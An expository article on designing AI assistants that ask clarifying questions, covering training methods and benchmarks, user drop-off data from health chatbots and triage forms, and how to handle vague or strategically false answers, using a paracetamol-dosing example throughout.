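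5. Prefer the candidate with the higher score. If a direct answer and a question tie, prefer the direct answer.
6. Train the model on these preferences.

Suppose two parents each have an 11 kg child, but their bottles of medicine have different strengths. The reply "6 mL" is right for one of them, so it scores 0.5. Asking about the strength lets the model give both parents the right dose, so it scores 1. If the model asks about the flavour, it still has to guess the dose, so it scores 0.5 at best, and a tie is settled in favour of the direct answer. Training therefore discourages useless questions without anyone having to label them.

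Zhang and colleagues compared this method with standard preferences on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 1,172 ambiguous and 788 clear questions. The new preferences raised F1, a score that rewards a model for producing the expected answers and penalises it for producing others, by 4–5%. When the models could choose between asking and answering, they chose about 3% more accurately than under existing methods. The gains are modest, but they support Herlihy and colleagues' explanation, since changing what the preferences measured changed how well the models asked.

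The scoring has two weaknesses for designing a gate that decides when to ask. It counts each distinct answer as one user, however rare that meaning is. If a request has two possible meanings and 95 people in 100 intend the same one, a question delays everyone to help five, yet the method would score it as if half of them needed it. A wrong answer also scores zero whether it misdates a film or doubles a drug dose, so the designer would have to account separately for how serious each error is.

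### Rewarding a question for what the reply adds

Reinforcement learning can be more precise about which question helped than training on preferences between whole replies. The model attempts each request several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses this approach in a method called CIGAsk, which adds up three scores.

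The first is for the final answer, based on how many of its words match the right one. The second is for each question, and depends on how much the user's reply helped:

gain = log P(right answer, given the conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer, given the conversation without the reply)

P is the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the right answer, and log is the natural logarithm. If learning the strength of the bottle raises the probability of "3 mL" from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is 1.39. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so the reward for this question is about 0.42. A question about flavour would not change the probability, so its reward would be zero.

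The copy of the model that scores the questions has to stay fixed. When the researchers let the model in training score its own questions, the reward shifted as the model changed, and the finished model asked clarifying questions for only 23% of ambiguous requests.

The third score depends on whether the model asked at all. If the request is ambiguous, asking scores 0.3 and not asking scores −0.3. If the request is clear, asking scores −0.3 and answering directly scores 0. Taken alone, these scores imply a threshold like the ones Horvitz derived. If p is the probability that a request is ambiguous, the expected score is 0.6p − 0.3 for asking and −0.3p for answering, so asking is better when p is above one third. If answering a clear request directly also scored 0.3, the threshold would be one half. The training algorithm rescales the rewards, so the real threshold will differ, but a designer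 who wants fewer needless questions can adjust the same scores.

The main test used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. One asks for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table gives figures for two years. Every version below started from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | Answer score (F1, out of 1) |
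|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Prompt to ask first every time | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Prompt that lets the model choose | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Training on example conversations only | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |
| CIGAsk without the score for when to ask | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
| CIGAsk without the score for each question | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |

The prompted model asked when it didn't need to and failed to ask when it should have. When it could choose whether to ask, it asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. CIGAsk asked more often about the ambiguous ones, and the last two rows of the table suggest how. Without the score for when to ask, the model seldom asked. Without the score for each question, it still asked fairly often but benefited less from the replies.

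Asking on 26% of clear requests leads to many needless questions, because most requests are clear. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous. At that proportion, CIGAsk would ask a clarifying question on roughly 14 of the 16 ambiguous requests in every 100 and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about three in five of its questions would be needless. If 30% of people left when asked, as in the invented example earlier, six or seven in every 100 would leave over a question that the assistant didn't need to ask.

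The test couldn't measure that loss because its users never left. GPT-4o simulated every user, had access to what each one meant, and always answered when asked. Each result also comes from a single training run.

The model's judgement may not carry over to other subjects either. On NQ Open, a general collection of Google searches that it hadn't trained on, CIGAsk asked for clarification on 9.4% of questions. It probably missed many that it should have asked about, because AmbigQA's questions come from the same collection and annotators judged more than half of them ambiguous. The researchers, however, regard the low rate as a sign of restraint.

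### Checklists of missing facts

CIGAsk rewards a question without specifying what the question should be about. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) instead gives each request a checklist. Its benchmark, AskBench, starts from existing test questions in mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. For half of the 800 conversations, a language model removes or blurs some of the facts and lists what it took out. For the other half, it keeps the facts but adds confident false claims that the assistant has to correct.

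In one example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain becomes "A patient presents with chest pain". The checklist includes his age, his medical history, how suddenly the pain began and the details of his heart tracing.

Their training method rewards a model for working through such a list:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers while it should still be gathering information | −2 |
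| Asks a question that matches nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the items | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them at once | 1 |
| Gives the right answer at the end | 1 |
| Gives a wrong answer at the end | −1 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2 |

Zhao and colleagues report that this training improved both accuracy and coverage, which is the share of answered requests where the model had first dealt with every item on the list. The weakness is that their lists are made of deleted facts, which aren't necessarily essential. If the heart tracing clearly shows a heart attack, the diagnosis is the same whether the man is 55 or 65, but the method would still reward a question about his age. Designers who use this method should first remove every item that doesn't change the answer.

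Every conversation in AskBench needs a question or a correction, so its score doesn't measure whether a model answers complete requests without asking. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measure how often a model keeps asking after it has covered the whole list, and how often it answers a clear instruction without asking anything. For the second measure they use IN3, a separate set of clear and vague instructions for AI agents.

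### Comparing asking with carrying on

A question can cover an item on a checklist, or raise the probability of the right answer, without being worth the trouble. The model might have done just as well by itself. CLEAT, a method from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, tests for this directly. From the same point in a conversation, it lets the model carry on several times, then makes it ask a particular question first and carry on again:

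value of asking = average score after asking − average score after carrying on

This score measures the value of information by trial. If an agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline, for example, a question about arrival time can score well, but one about airline preference can't, because the answer wouldn't help the agent choose between them.

The measured value of a question also depends on the model. A model that ignores replies gains nothing from asking, and a model that learns to manage without a fact no longer needs to ask for it. CLEAT therefore repeats the comparison throughout training. A deployed assistant can't replay a conversation with a real person, so a small second model, called the controller, learns to predict the value of each possible question. The assistant asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

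On IN3, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with CLEAT asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, it was right about whether to ask in 84% of cases, up from 66% before training. Because the overall figure is lower than the one for vague instructions, the model must have asked needlessly about more than 16% of the clear ones.

The same model's accuracy on AskBench's incomplete questions rose from 38.7% to 48.4%. The share for which it obtained every fact listed as missing rose from 24.2% to 34.9%, so it still answered most of these questions without all the listed facts. It must have answered some correctly by luck or because a listed fact wasn't essential.

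CLEAT's threshold of zero is too low for most products. It applies when a benchmark has no penalty for questions, and it makes the assistant ask even when the expected improvement is tiny. A designer should set the threshold at the estimated loss from asking, including the answers people miss because they leave. That loss can't be estimated from the simulated users in CLEAT, CIGAsk and AskBench, although researchers have tried one trained assistant for image requests with real people.

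### When to release the answer

Once the assistant has asked, it has to decide after each reply whether to answer. This is easy if the reply is precise, but people also reply vaguely, change the subject or refuse. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) test models on six kinds of reply in *ClarifyMT-Bench*. They wrote or collected 1,020 ambiguous requests and simulated all six kinds of reply to each, for a total of 6,120 conversations.

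Under the proposed stopping rule, the assistant should in principle answer once it has every required fact and no two statements conflict. The second condition matters because a fact the assistant has been given may be unreliable, for example when a parent says that the child weighs 11 kg and later says 8 kg.

The benchmark generally treats an answer as the right response to a precise reply or a refusal, and another question as the right response to everything else. For a gate on a medicine dose, the refusal needs different treatment. Here is how a parent might respond when asked what strength is on the label:

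| Kind of reply | Example | Benchmark's next step | Next step for a dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | "250 mg per 5 mL" | Answer | Give the dose |
| Vague | "The normal one, I think" | Ask | Ask for the numbers on the label |
| Off-topic | "She hates the taste" | Ask | Ask again, and say where to look |
| Contradictory | "It's the 120. It says 250 on it" | Ask | Mention both numbers and ask which is printed on the label |
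| Factually wrong | "5 mg per 5 mL" | Ask | Name the two strengths on sale and ask the parent to check |
| Refusal | "Just tell me how much" | Answer | Give the dose for each strength, or suggest a pharmacist |

A refusal is a good reason to stop asking, but the assistant still lacks the missing fact. If it replied "6 mL" to a parent who refused to check the label, the gate would only have delayed the answer.

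Luo and colleagues tested ten models from 2025 and earlier. These four show how widely the results varied:

| Model | Answered after a precise reply | Asked again after a vague reply | Asked again after a contradictory reply | Answered after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 82% | 82% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 95% | 92% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 96% | 97% | 15% |
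| Qwen-2.5-7B | 97% | 37% | 42% | 73% |

Averaged over all six kinds of reply, the ten models chose correctly between 58% and 77% of the time. A model that always asked again would be right for four of the six kinds, or about 67% of the time, and several of the ten did barely better than that. Claude and Gemini handled bad replies well but often asked another question after a good one. Qwen usually answered, however little information the reply contained.

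The researchers conclude that models increasingly answer too soon as a conversation goes on, but they overstate how clearly their figures support this. Qwen was right 87.4% of the time on the first turn and 57.9% of the time after the first reply. Its reported score for the second turn, 50.6%, is the product of these two figures, and the other models' scores follow the same pattern. A conversation therefore seems to be scored as correct only if every decision so far was right, and a score calculated this way falls between the first and second turns even if the model's judgement is steady.

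Luo and colleagues also built a system, ClarifyAgent, that breaks the decision into steps. It marks each fact as filled, unfilled or in conflict, and identifies which of the six kinds of user it is probably dealing with. Then it updates its record, decides whether to ask or answer, and writes the reply. ClarifyAgent raised average accuracy after the first reply from 58% to 88% with Qwen-2.5-7B, and from 71% to 88% with Llama-3.1-8B.

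With ClarifyAgent, however, Qwen answered after 85% of precise replies, down from 97%, so about one cooperative user in seven got a needless extra question. Removing the step that identifies the kind of user raised the figure for precise replies to 92% but lowered accuracy on vague replies from 86% to 67%. For film recommendations, a designer might reasonably prefer the version without that step.

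The record of facts is the part most worth copying. The assistant should check it after every message, including the first, and answer as soon as the facts are sufficient. Stronger models need this check too. In the MT-InfoSeek puzzles, GPT-5 usually kept asking questions after it had enough facts to answer. If a second, more specific question also fails to get the missing fact, the assistant should stop asking and treat the reply like a refusal.

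### What the failures look like in the logs

An operator can look for the right pattern in conversation logs to learn how its assistant behaves with its own users, which benchmarks can't measure.

Some assistants ask whether or not a fact is missing, and the overall share of conversations with a question does little to reveal this. In the CIGAsk tests, the prompted model that could choose whether to ask would have asked about 40% of the time on PACIFIC, but more often when the request was clear than when it wasn't. To detect the problem, someone has to read a sample of first messages, mark which ones already contain every essential fact, and compare how often the assistant asked about each group. If the two rates are similar, the assistant isn't responding to what is missing. The usual causes are a prompt with instructions to ask but none on when not to, and training data with no complete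 requests.

A user who repeats the original request is a sign that the model asked too vaguely. In an example from Li, Wu and Meng, a prompted model responded to the question about the operating loss by asking for more context. The user only repeated that they wanted the operating loss carryforward, and the model gave a wrong figure. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019 and answered correctly. An operator can measure this as the share of the model's questions that add a new essential fact to the log.

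With some vague questions, the model is hardly asking the user anything. When the researchers removed CIGAsk's score for when to ask, about twice as many of its questions failed. Often the model had asked something and supplied a plausible answer in the same message, or had just restated the request. Counting question marks would wrongly credit the first kind of failure and miss the second.

An assistant sometimes asks for something the user has already said. The user then repeats the value, often with some irritation ("as I said, 11 kilos"). A search for repeated values will find most cases if it treats "11 kg" and "eleven kilos" as the same. The cause may be a fixed list of questions that the assistant asks regardless of the first message, or a long conversation in which the model has lost track of what the user said. Keeping a running record of the user's facts deals with both. Reviewers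 should leave out cases where the assistant had a reason to check, such as when the user gave two different weights in one conversation.

The most dangerous failure, and the easiest to overlook, is answering after a useless reply. The assistant asks for the strength of a medicine, the parent writes "the normal one, I think", and the assistant says to give 6 mL. This conversation looks like a success in a report that counts only questions asked and answers delivered. To find the problem, the operator has to check that each essential value behind the answer came from something the user wrote. The 6 mL depends on a strength of 120 mg per 5 mL, which the parent never mentioned. Code can run the same check before the answer goes out and hold back the dose unless the parent has given exactly one of the two possible strengths.

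## Keeping people from leaving before they get an answer

An assistant can ask for the right fact and still fail, because the person may close the window instead of replying. The completion rate is the share of people asked who supply the facts and receive an answer. In the earlier invented example, the gate did better than a branching answer if more than 40% of people replied. If everyone who left went on to guess, that threshold was 64%.

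Few researchers have observed when people stop answering an assistant's questions. The closest test is in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, the October 2026 paper that supplied the value-of-information formula. The researchers trained an assistant to ask about image requests, then let 76 people end the questioning whenever they liked.

### Fewer and longer questions

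To train the assistant, the researchers needed requests with known gaps. They made them from very detailed descriptions of photographs:

1. A language model split each description into separate details, such as the colour of a car, and wrote a yes-or-no check for each one.
2. A program hid between one and 15 of the details, picking important ones more often, and a model rewrote the rest as a short request.
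3. The assistant saw only the short request. It could question a simulated user, who had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked.
4. The assistant wrote its own full description, and another model checked how many of the hidden details it contained. That share was the reward.

The assistant tried each request 32 times, and training favoured the attempts that scored above the average for that request. Details the assistant could guess turned up in most attempts, so they made little difference to the reward, and useful questions made more. With a simulated user who answered every question, the trained assistant recovered 78% of the hidden details, up from 28% before training. When neither version could ask questions, they recovered 14% and 15%.

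The researchers preregistered the human test. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image and answered questions one at a time. The assistant would ask up to 15 questions, but the participant could stop at any point and get the image. Everyone did three rounds with each version of the assistant, for a total of 456, and participants answered a median of three questions per round.

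| Average per round | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time taken | 534 s | 440 s |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph (1 would be a perfect match) | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions and got closer matches with the trained assistant, although its questions were about 21 words longer and their replies about 17 words longer. They read and wrote more in total but still finished sooner. They may have saved some of that time by waiting less, because the trained assistant generated about half as much text per round, and nearly all of the reduction was in its hidden reasoning.

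The improvement was clearest when people answered three to five questions. The researchers found no significant difference when people answered one question or none, so the result provides little evidence about a gate that asks a single question.

They also trained a version on impatient simulated users, who could stop at any time, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. This version gained no clear advantage. When the test users were impatient too, it recovered 66% of the hidden details, against 69% for the version trained on patient users. The program set each simulated user's patience at random beforehand. The researchers suggest that real people may instead stop when they feel they have said what matters, which would explain why people stopped sooner with the better assistant.

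The study made it unusually easy for an assistant to get answers. The researchers paid participants $12 an hour plus a bonus, and every answer was in a photograph that stayed on screen, whereas a parent may have to go and find the scales. The test also covered only one task, with one small model and its untrained counterpart. Most importantly, participants who stopped answering still got their image, but a parent who doesn't answer a required question gets no dose. The three answers per round therefore measure how much questioning people will accept before they would rather have the result, not how many would leave with nothing.

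### How many people finish

Online health services give a better idea of how many people leave, because most require answers before giving advice. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) counts sessions on Symptomate, a free symptom checker that lets people choose between a form with closed questions and a chat. *Utilization of Self-Diagnosis Health Chatbots in Real-World Settings* (Fan, Chao and colleagues, 2021) analyses six months of logs from DoctorBot, a Chinese chatbot that suggests diagnoses. In Quebec, people must answer triage questions before a crisis chat about suicide, and *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* (Côté and Lane, 2024) reports where they dropped out.

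Simple forms can do much better at keeping people until they get an answer. *Real-World Evidence Shows Gaps in Awareness, Medical Help-Seeking, and Diagnosis* gives figures for a questionnaire about menstrual symptoms, and *Real-World Evaluation of the Eye+Dot Online Triage Support Tool* gives figures for a form that opticians sent to patients with eye problems.

| Service | Who counts as starting | Finished |
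|---|---|---|
| Menstrual symptom questionnaire | 3,546 people who opened it | 94% |
| Eye triage form | 244 patients who agreed to receive it | 93% |
| Symptomate, closed questions | 137,676 sessions | 73% |
| DoctorBot | 47,684 sessions | 64% |
| Symptomate, chat | 30,491 sessions | 54% |
| Suicide.ca triage | 6,300 people who answered the first question | 43% |

In the invented example, a completion rate of 54% would justify the gate if the people who left did nothing, but not if they all guessed. But a two-question gate should lose fewer people than Symptomate's chat, which asks for far more than a weight and a strength.

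When an assistant asks questions before answering, the count of people who leave should start when they see the first question, because some leave on reading it. *Developing and testing a web‐based intervention to encourage early help‐seeking* describes a website for people with possible symptoms of lung cancer. Of its 2,463 visitors, 76% left without clicking on anything and about 5% (130) finished the study. If the researchers had started counting at the first answer, the completion rate would have looked much higher.

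The most useful comparison is between Symptomate's form and its chat, because the same medical software chooses the questions in both. Among people who finished, the chat took a median of 8 minutes 21 seconds, compared with 4 minutes 25 seconds for the form. Typing and reading probably made some users leave the chat. But people chose which version to use, and a "try chatbot" button may attract some who are just curious. The chat also asked an extra open question about recent changes in the person's life. Marecka and most of the other researchers work for the company that makes Symptomate, but the lower completion rate for its newer product, the chat, doesn't favor the company.

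### Does every extra question lose people?

People don't leave at an even rate as they answer questions, and many of the losses often come early. If each question lost 5% of the people who saw it, 95% would remain after one question, 90% after two and 60% after ten. In practice, more than half of the people who abandoned DoctorBot left within the first five rounds. In the menstrual questionnaire, nearly half of the 204 people who dropped out left before answering anything, and after the third question most questions lost about 0.2% or less. *Latent classes associated with the intention to use a symptom checker* reports a similar pattern for a student survey, where 57% of the dropouts left at the introduction page.

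These patterns make the opening message especially important, but they don't prove that later questions don't drive people away. The least patient people leave first, so those who reach the tenth question are the most willing to answer it. Fan and colleagues also found that longer conversations were less likely to end early, but this is partly true by definition, because leaving early makes a conversation short.

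Nobody seems to have published how many more people leave when a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude asks a question first than when it answers at once, though designers need that figure most. The nearest data come from narrower tools. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 900 conversations between adult users and chatbots that teachers had set up. In 28% of them, the user sent one message and left after the reply, but some had presumably got what they wanted. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), healthcare professionals used a chat tool to query clinical data. They resolved 40 of 42 clarification exchanges with the tool, 36 of them in a single round, and the other two ended without a reply. The professionals had agreed to take part in a study, though, so they had more reason to reply than someone at home.

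Data from large public services don't necessarily show how many people leave before they get an answer either. *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* cites 661,987 completed sessions with England's online triage service in April 2024, but that count doesn't include people who gave up.

### Who leaves

The Quebec triage ended by asking for the person's first name or an alias, which had no bearing on how urgently they needed help. Of the 5,825 people who saw this question, 3,114 left without answering, or 87% of everyone lost after the first question. The five questions about suicidal thoughts lost only about 4%. Côté and Lane suspect that being asked for a name, even an invented one, made people feel less anonymous. The logs aren't enough to confirm this.

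People who said they planned to attempt suicide within minutes or hours were about as likely to abandon the triage as anyone else, so a designer can't assume that people with the most at stake will put up with more questions.

People are also reluctant to disclose facts that a service has good reason to ask for. In the menstrual questionnaire, the questions about contraception lost 0.4% of respondents, about twice as many as the other later questions. That loss was tiny, but these respondents had already chosen to answer questions about their periods. A parent who fears the authorities may react differently to a question about a child's injury.

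Limited literacy is harder to see in a log. Fan and colleagues found that DoctorBot users took 91 seconds on average to answer symptom questions but only 18 seconds to answer questions about themselves, such as their age. Of the conversations that included symptom questions, 20% ended on one, compared with 4% for personal details. Conversations usually contain many more symptom questions, which explains some of the difference, but the long pauses suggest people also found them hard. One person with a headache had to say whether they also had a fever, vomiting, a stuffy nose, a cough or chest tightness, and left at the next question.

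Some people need help to finish. Among the 136 eye patients for whom the opticians recorded how they completed the form, 19 did it by phone with a receptionist. Without that option, some of them might have dropped out. An assistant that offers no other way to answer will lose such people, and its logs won't show whether they left because they needed help or because they were in a hurry or interrupted.

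### Making the questions easier to answer

Designers have plenty of advice on how to word a request for facts, but much less evidence for it. For example, after seeing how many people left DoctorBot, Fan and colleagues recommended explaining why a fact is needed, but they didn't test this. The explanation is still worth including in the paracetamol case, because a parent who reads that the liquid comes in two strengths has learned something that may prevent an overdose, even if they never reply.

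The evidence on how many questions to ask at once is better. In 21% of the conversations that Liu and colleagues collected, the chatbot asked several questions in one message and the user answered at most one. The researchers then added instructions to ten of the chatbots, including one to request a single thing at a time, and tested them with 200 college students. The problem fell from 27.7% of conversations to 1.1%. Users can't leave several questions unanswered when a chatbot asks only one, so the drop shows that the chatbots followed the instruction, not that more people stayed. Chatbots also gave away a solution too early in more conversations, 9.8% compared with 6.0% before, so a designer who tells a model to ask less should check that it hasn't started to guess.

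Many of those chatbots were tutors, whose questions take some thought to answer. A child's weight and the strength on a label are short facts, so the paracetamol assistant can still ask for both in one message as numbered questions. If the parent answers only one, the assistant should keep that answer and ask only for the other.

Ready-made options save typing, and the best data on them come from web search. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) studied a Microsoft Bing feature that showed a question with two to five clickable answers above the search results. Their logs cover 74.6 million times that a user saw such a question. The number of options made little difference to how often people clicked. Questions with two options drew 5% fewer clicks than average, and those with three to five drew 3–5% more.

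Click rates varied much more with the question's wording. Specific questions such as "Who are you shopping for?" drew far more clicks than general ones such as "What would you like to know about this?", and the best and worst templates differed by as much as 500%. People who had typed a full question clicked 64% more often than people who had typed something else, which is encouraging for chatbots, where full questions are common. But different searches triggered different wordings, so some of these gaps reflect what people were looking for. The search results also appeared just below the question, so people could ignore it and still see them.

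Clicks aren't a good target in themselves. *MIMICS* (2020), which describes a set of similar search data, warns that engagement with a clarifying question doesn't necessarily match its quality. If the assistant lists options for the bottle's concentration, a parent can tap "120 mg/5 mL" without getting up to look. The assistant should ask the parent to read the label and offer a third option, "I can't tell", so that nobody has to guess to continue.

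None of these studies tested whether people stay longer if they know how many questions remain. Since so many leave at the start, it makes sense to give the number in the first message. For a short set of questions, the words "two things" are enough. Telling people there are thirty questions might scare them away, but if the assistant hid the number, they would just leave later, after wasting several minutes.

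The case for giving safe general information before the questions also rests on reasoning rather than a trial. Putting this information first makes the message longer, and a few people may stop reading before they reach the questions, but everyone who leaves will have learned something useful. For paracetamol, the warning signs and the four-hour gap between doses fit in two short sentences.

### Two ways to ask about paracetamol

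Here is a badly worded gate for the parent who asks how much paracetamol to give:

> To give accurate guidance, I need your child's full name, date of birth, weight, medical history and current symptoms, and the product you are using. I cannot assist until you provide this information.

The message asks for six things without explaining any of them. It starts by asking for a name, and more than half of the people in Quebec left at that kind of request. It also asks for "current symptoms", the kind of description that slowed DoctorBot's users down. The one question about the bottle is too vague, because a parent could truthfully answer "the pink one" without giving the medicine's strength. The last sentence turns a request into a threat and offers no alternative to a parent who has no scales.

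A better version asks only for the two essential facts:

> If she is hard to wake, is struggling to breathe or has hit her head, she needs medical help now. Otherwise, roughly what does she weigh? And does the label say 120 mg/5 mL or 250 mg/5 mL, or can't you tell? I'm asking because the dose depends on her weight and the liquid comes in two strengths. If you can't find one of these, you can tell me and I'll suggest another way. Doses need to be at least four hours apart.

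If the parent has already given the weight, the assistant should leave out both the question and the explanation about weight, or the parent may wonder whether it read the message.

Getting the parent to answer questions first creates a further risk. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences, each with two options, and the other half got an answer at once. Some of the assistant's answers contained a deliberate mistake that broke a stated requirement, such as a two-week wait for a lock that had to be fitted within a week.

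People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39%. They were also more likely to accept a mistake if it was in a part of the plan that the assistant had asked about. The answers they received had been tailored to their preferences, so a better fit may explain some of the extra acceptance, but it probably doesn't explain why they accepted so many mistakes in those parts.

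A parent who has just supplied a child's weight and the medicine's strength may assume that the dose is right. The assistant should therefore repeat both facts beside the dose: "For 11 kg and a label that reads 250 mg/5 mL, give 3 mL." If the assistant has misread the weight or the parent has picked up the other bottle, the parent may then notice the mistake before giving the medicine.

### When the person can't or won't say

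Some people will reply without supplying the fact. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a test with simulated users who had a one-in-five chance of brushing off each question, with replies such as "Just go with your best guess" or "I don't remember exactly". Although the method being tested was not designed for such replies, it still gave more correct answers than the alternatives when the assistant decided when to stop asking. An assistant that asks questions can therefore still be useful despite a few useless replies, at least for the factual questions in that test.

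"Just go with your best guess" is a refusal, while "I don't remember" means the person can't supply the fact. The two call for different responses. An answer that covers each possibility can work for someone who refuses, since they still know the fact, but someone who doesn't know it can't tell which possibility applies to them.

| What happens | What the assistant can offer |
|---|---|
| The parent gives the weight but won't say what is on the label | A branching answer: "At 11 kg, give 6 mL if the label reads 120 mg/5 mL, or 3 mL if it reads 250 mg/5 mL." |
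| The label has worn off | Deferral: don't use this bottle until a pharmacist has identified it |
| The parent has no scales | The official dose for the child's age, if the country's health authority publishes one; otherwise a pharmacist |
| The parent doesn't know whether someone else has just given her a dose | A cautious provisional answer: assume that someone has, and wait four hours |

A cautious provisional answer assumes whichever value would do least harm if it were wrong. This works for the last case in the table, where a mistaken assumption only delays the medicine. For the worn label, a pharmacist is the better choice, because the assumption is safe only if the parent also does what the assistant expects afterwards. For an 11 kg child, the assistant could assume the stronger liquid and suggest 3 mL, which at worst would be half the right dose. But a parent who sees no improvement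 might decide that the dose was too small and give more, this time from a bottle that really is the stronger one.

The assistant should also detect when its questions are no longer getting useful answers. DoctorBot questioned one user for 19 rounds, although nearly every reply was "unclear". Fan and colleagues doubt that this person had a real complaint, but a confused patient could give the same replies. After a second failed attempt, the assistant should offer a fallback without waiting for the person to ask.

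If an assistant refers someone elsewhere instead of answering, it should make the next step as short as possible. A parent told to "consult a healthcare professional" at three in the morning still has to work out whom to ring, what to say and whether anyone is open. The assistant can help more by suggesting a pharmacist, or a telephone health line if the pharmacy is closed, and writing out what the parent has already said, such as "She weighs 11 kg, and I can't read the strength on the bottle," so that the parent can read it aloud instead of starting again.

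## Dealing with false or strategic answers

Some people answer every question but don't tell the truth. They are harder to detect than people who leave or say "I can't tell", because a conversation based on a false reply looks like a success in the logs.

### Who gains from a false reply

As the paracetamol and sedative examples showed earlier, people have every reason to be truthful when a fact only makes the answer correct, but when it decides who may have the answer, those who don't qualify have a reason to lie. A strategic answer is a false or shaded reply given to obtain a particular result, and for someone who would otherwise get nothing, it pays if:

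(1 − q) × B > q × K

A person gains by lying when B > qK, where B is how much they want what the lie would get them, q is the chance that someone catches it, and K is how much being caught would harm them. In an anonymous chat, q and K are both close to zero, so even a small benefit is enough to make lying worthwhile. The formula leaves out conscience, which stops many people from lying even when they would gain from it.

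B depends on what people want rather than what is good for them. The earlier test for telling the two kinds of question apart was whether a liar would get the wrong advice for their own case. It works for a parent who wants the right dose, but it fails for someone who is set on having a medicine and thinks the rules are too strict, because they may lie even though the rules exist to protect them.

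Sometimes the fact an assistant needs to give a safe answer can also lead it to refuse. Suppose an adult asks when they can next take codeine, an opioid painkiller, and the assistant asks how many tablets they have had today. The safe answer depends on the number, but a high number may also suggest misuse, and the operator may want the assistant to stop helping. If people learn that a high number ends the conversation, those who have taken the most will have a reason to report fewer, and the assistant may then tell them that another tablet is safe.

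The designer can avoid this by making sure that an honest reply gets the person useful help. If the number is high, the assistant should tell the person not to take any more and how to get medical advice now, without accusing them of anything. An operator that also has to screen for misuse should rely on something else, such as a pharmacy's dispensing records. More generally, a designer can consider what a person would lose by truthfully giving each possible reply to a question, because some people will lie if the truth would keep them from getting something they want.

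### Weight-loss medicines by questionnaire

British online pharmacies have had to deal with false or strategic answers from customers seeking weight-loss injections such as Wegovy and Mounjaro. Eligibility depends largely on body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Some pharmacies accepted whatever weight and height the customer typed into a questionnaire.

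The medicine could harm some of the customers who have a reason to lie. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Staying safe with online pharmacies* points out that people with eating disorders may want weight-loss medicines and are unlikely to disclose the disorder on a form.

The General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates pharmacies in Great Britain, tightened its rules in February 2025. Its *Guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance* (2025) bars prescribers from relying on a questionnaire alone for these medicines. They must check the person's weight, height or BMI another way, such as through a video consultation, an in-person appointment, medical records or the person's general practitioner. A phone call isn't enough, presumably because the prescriber would only hear the same claim again. A prescriber who can't verify the facts should direct the person to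 a service that can assess them.

It is unclear how many customers lied. The GPhC's *Weight management medicines and services* (2026) reviews 1,307 concerns that the regulator received in 2024 and 2025, 11% of them about poor or inappropriate BMI checks. Some described people with a history of eating disorders whose BMI nobody had properly checked. But the review counts complaints rather than lies, and the GPhC analysed them as reported, without looking at what investigators later found. Complaints about BMI also rose after new guidance made the requirement better known. The National Pharmacy Association's *Pharmacies back new GPhC online weight loss jab rules* (2025) refers to only "a small number of patients" who had obtained higher-risk medicines without a proper consultation, but the association represents pharmacies.

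Some sellers had little interest in catching false answers. Inspectors found pharmacies with no process for verifying weight, and the GPhC received evidence that some pharmacies used online forums to promote sellers with inadequate checks. An operator that profits when its assistant grants a request has the same conflict of interest, so someone else should audit its checks.

### Shaded answers in triage

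Questions about symptoms help identify the right care, but when appointments are scarce, the answers also determine who gets one, which gives people a reason to exaggerate. *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services*, a South African study, reports that some patients overstated or invented symptoms to be seen sooner. Doctors noticed during the consultation that the patients' condition didn't match what they had reported, but usually treated them anyway because it was easier than arguing.

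People sometimes overstate or understate their problems because of what they think will happen if they answer truthfully. Dorata, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *I wish they heard my story rather than my conditions*, interviewed 12 people aged 18 to 26 about mental health assessments in the UK. One man put 10 for nearly everything on a questionnaire because he thought a lower score would disqualify him from support. A woman hid how unwell she was because she expected staff to admit her to hospital if she told the truth. With only 12 interviews, the study can't show how common either behaviour is.

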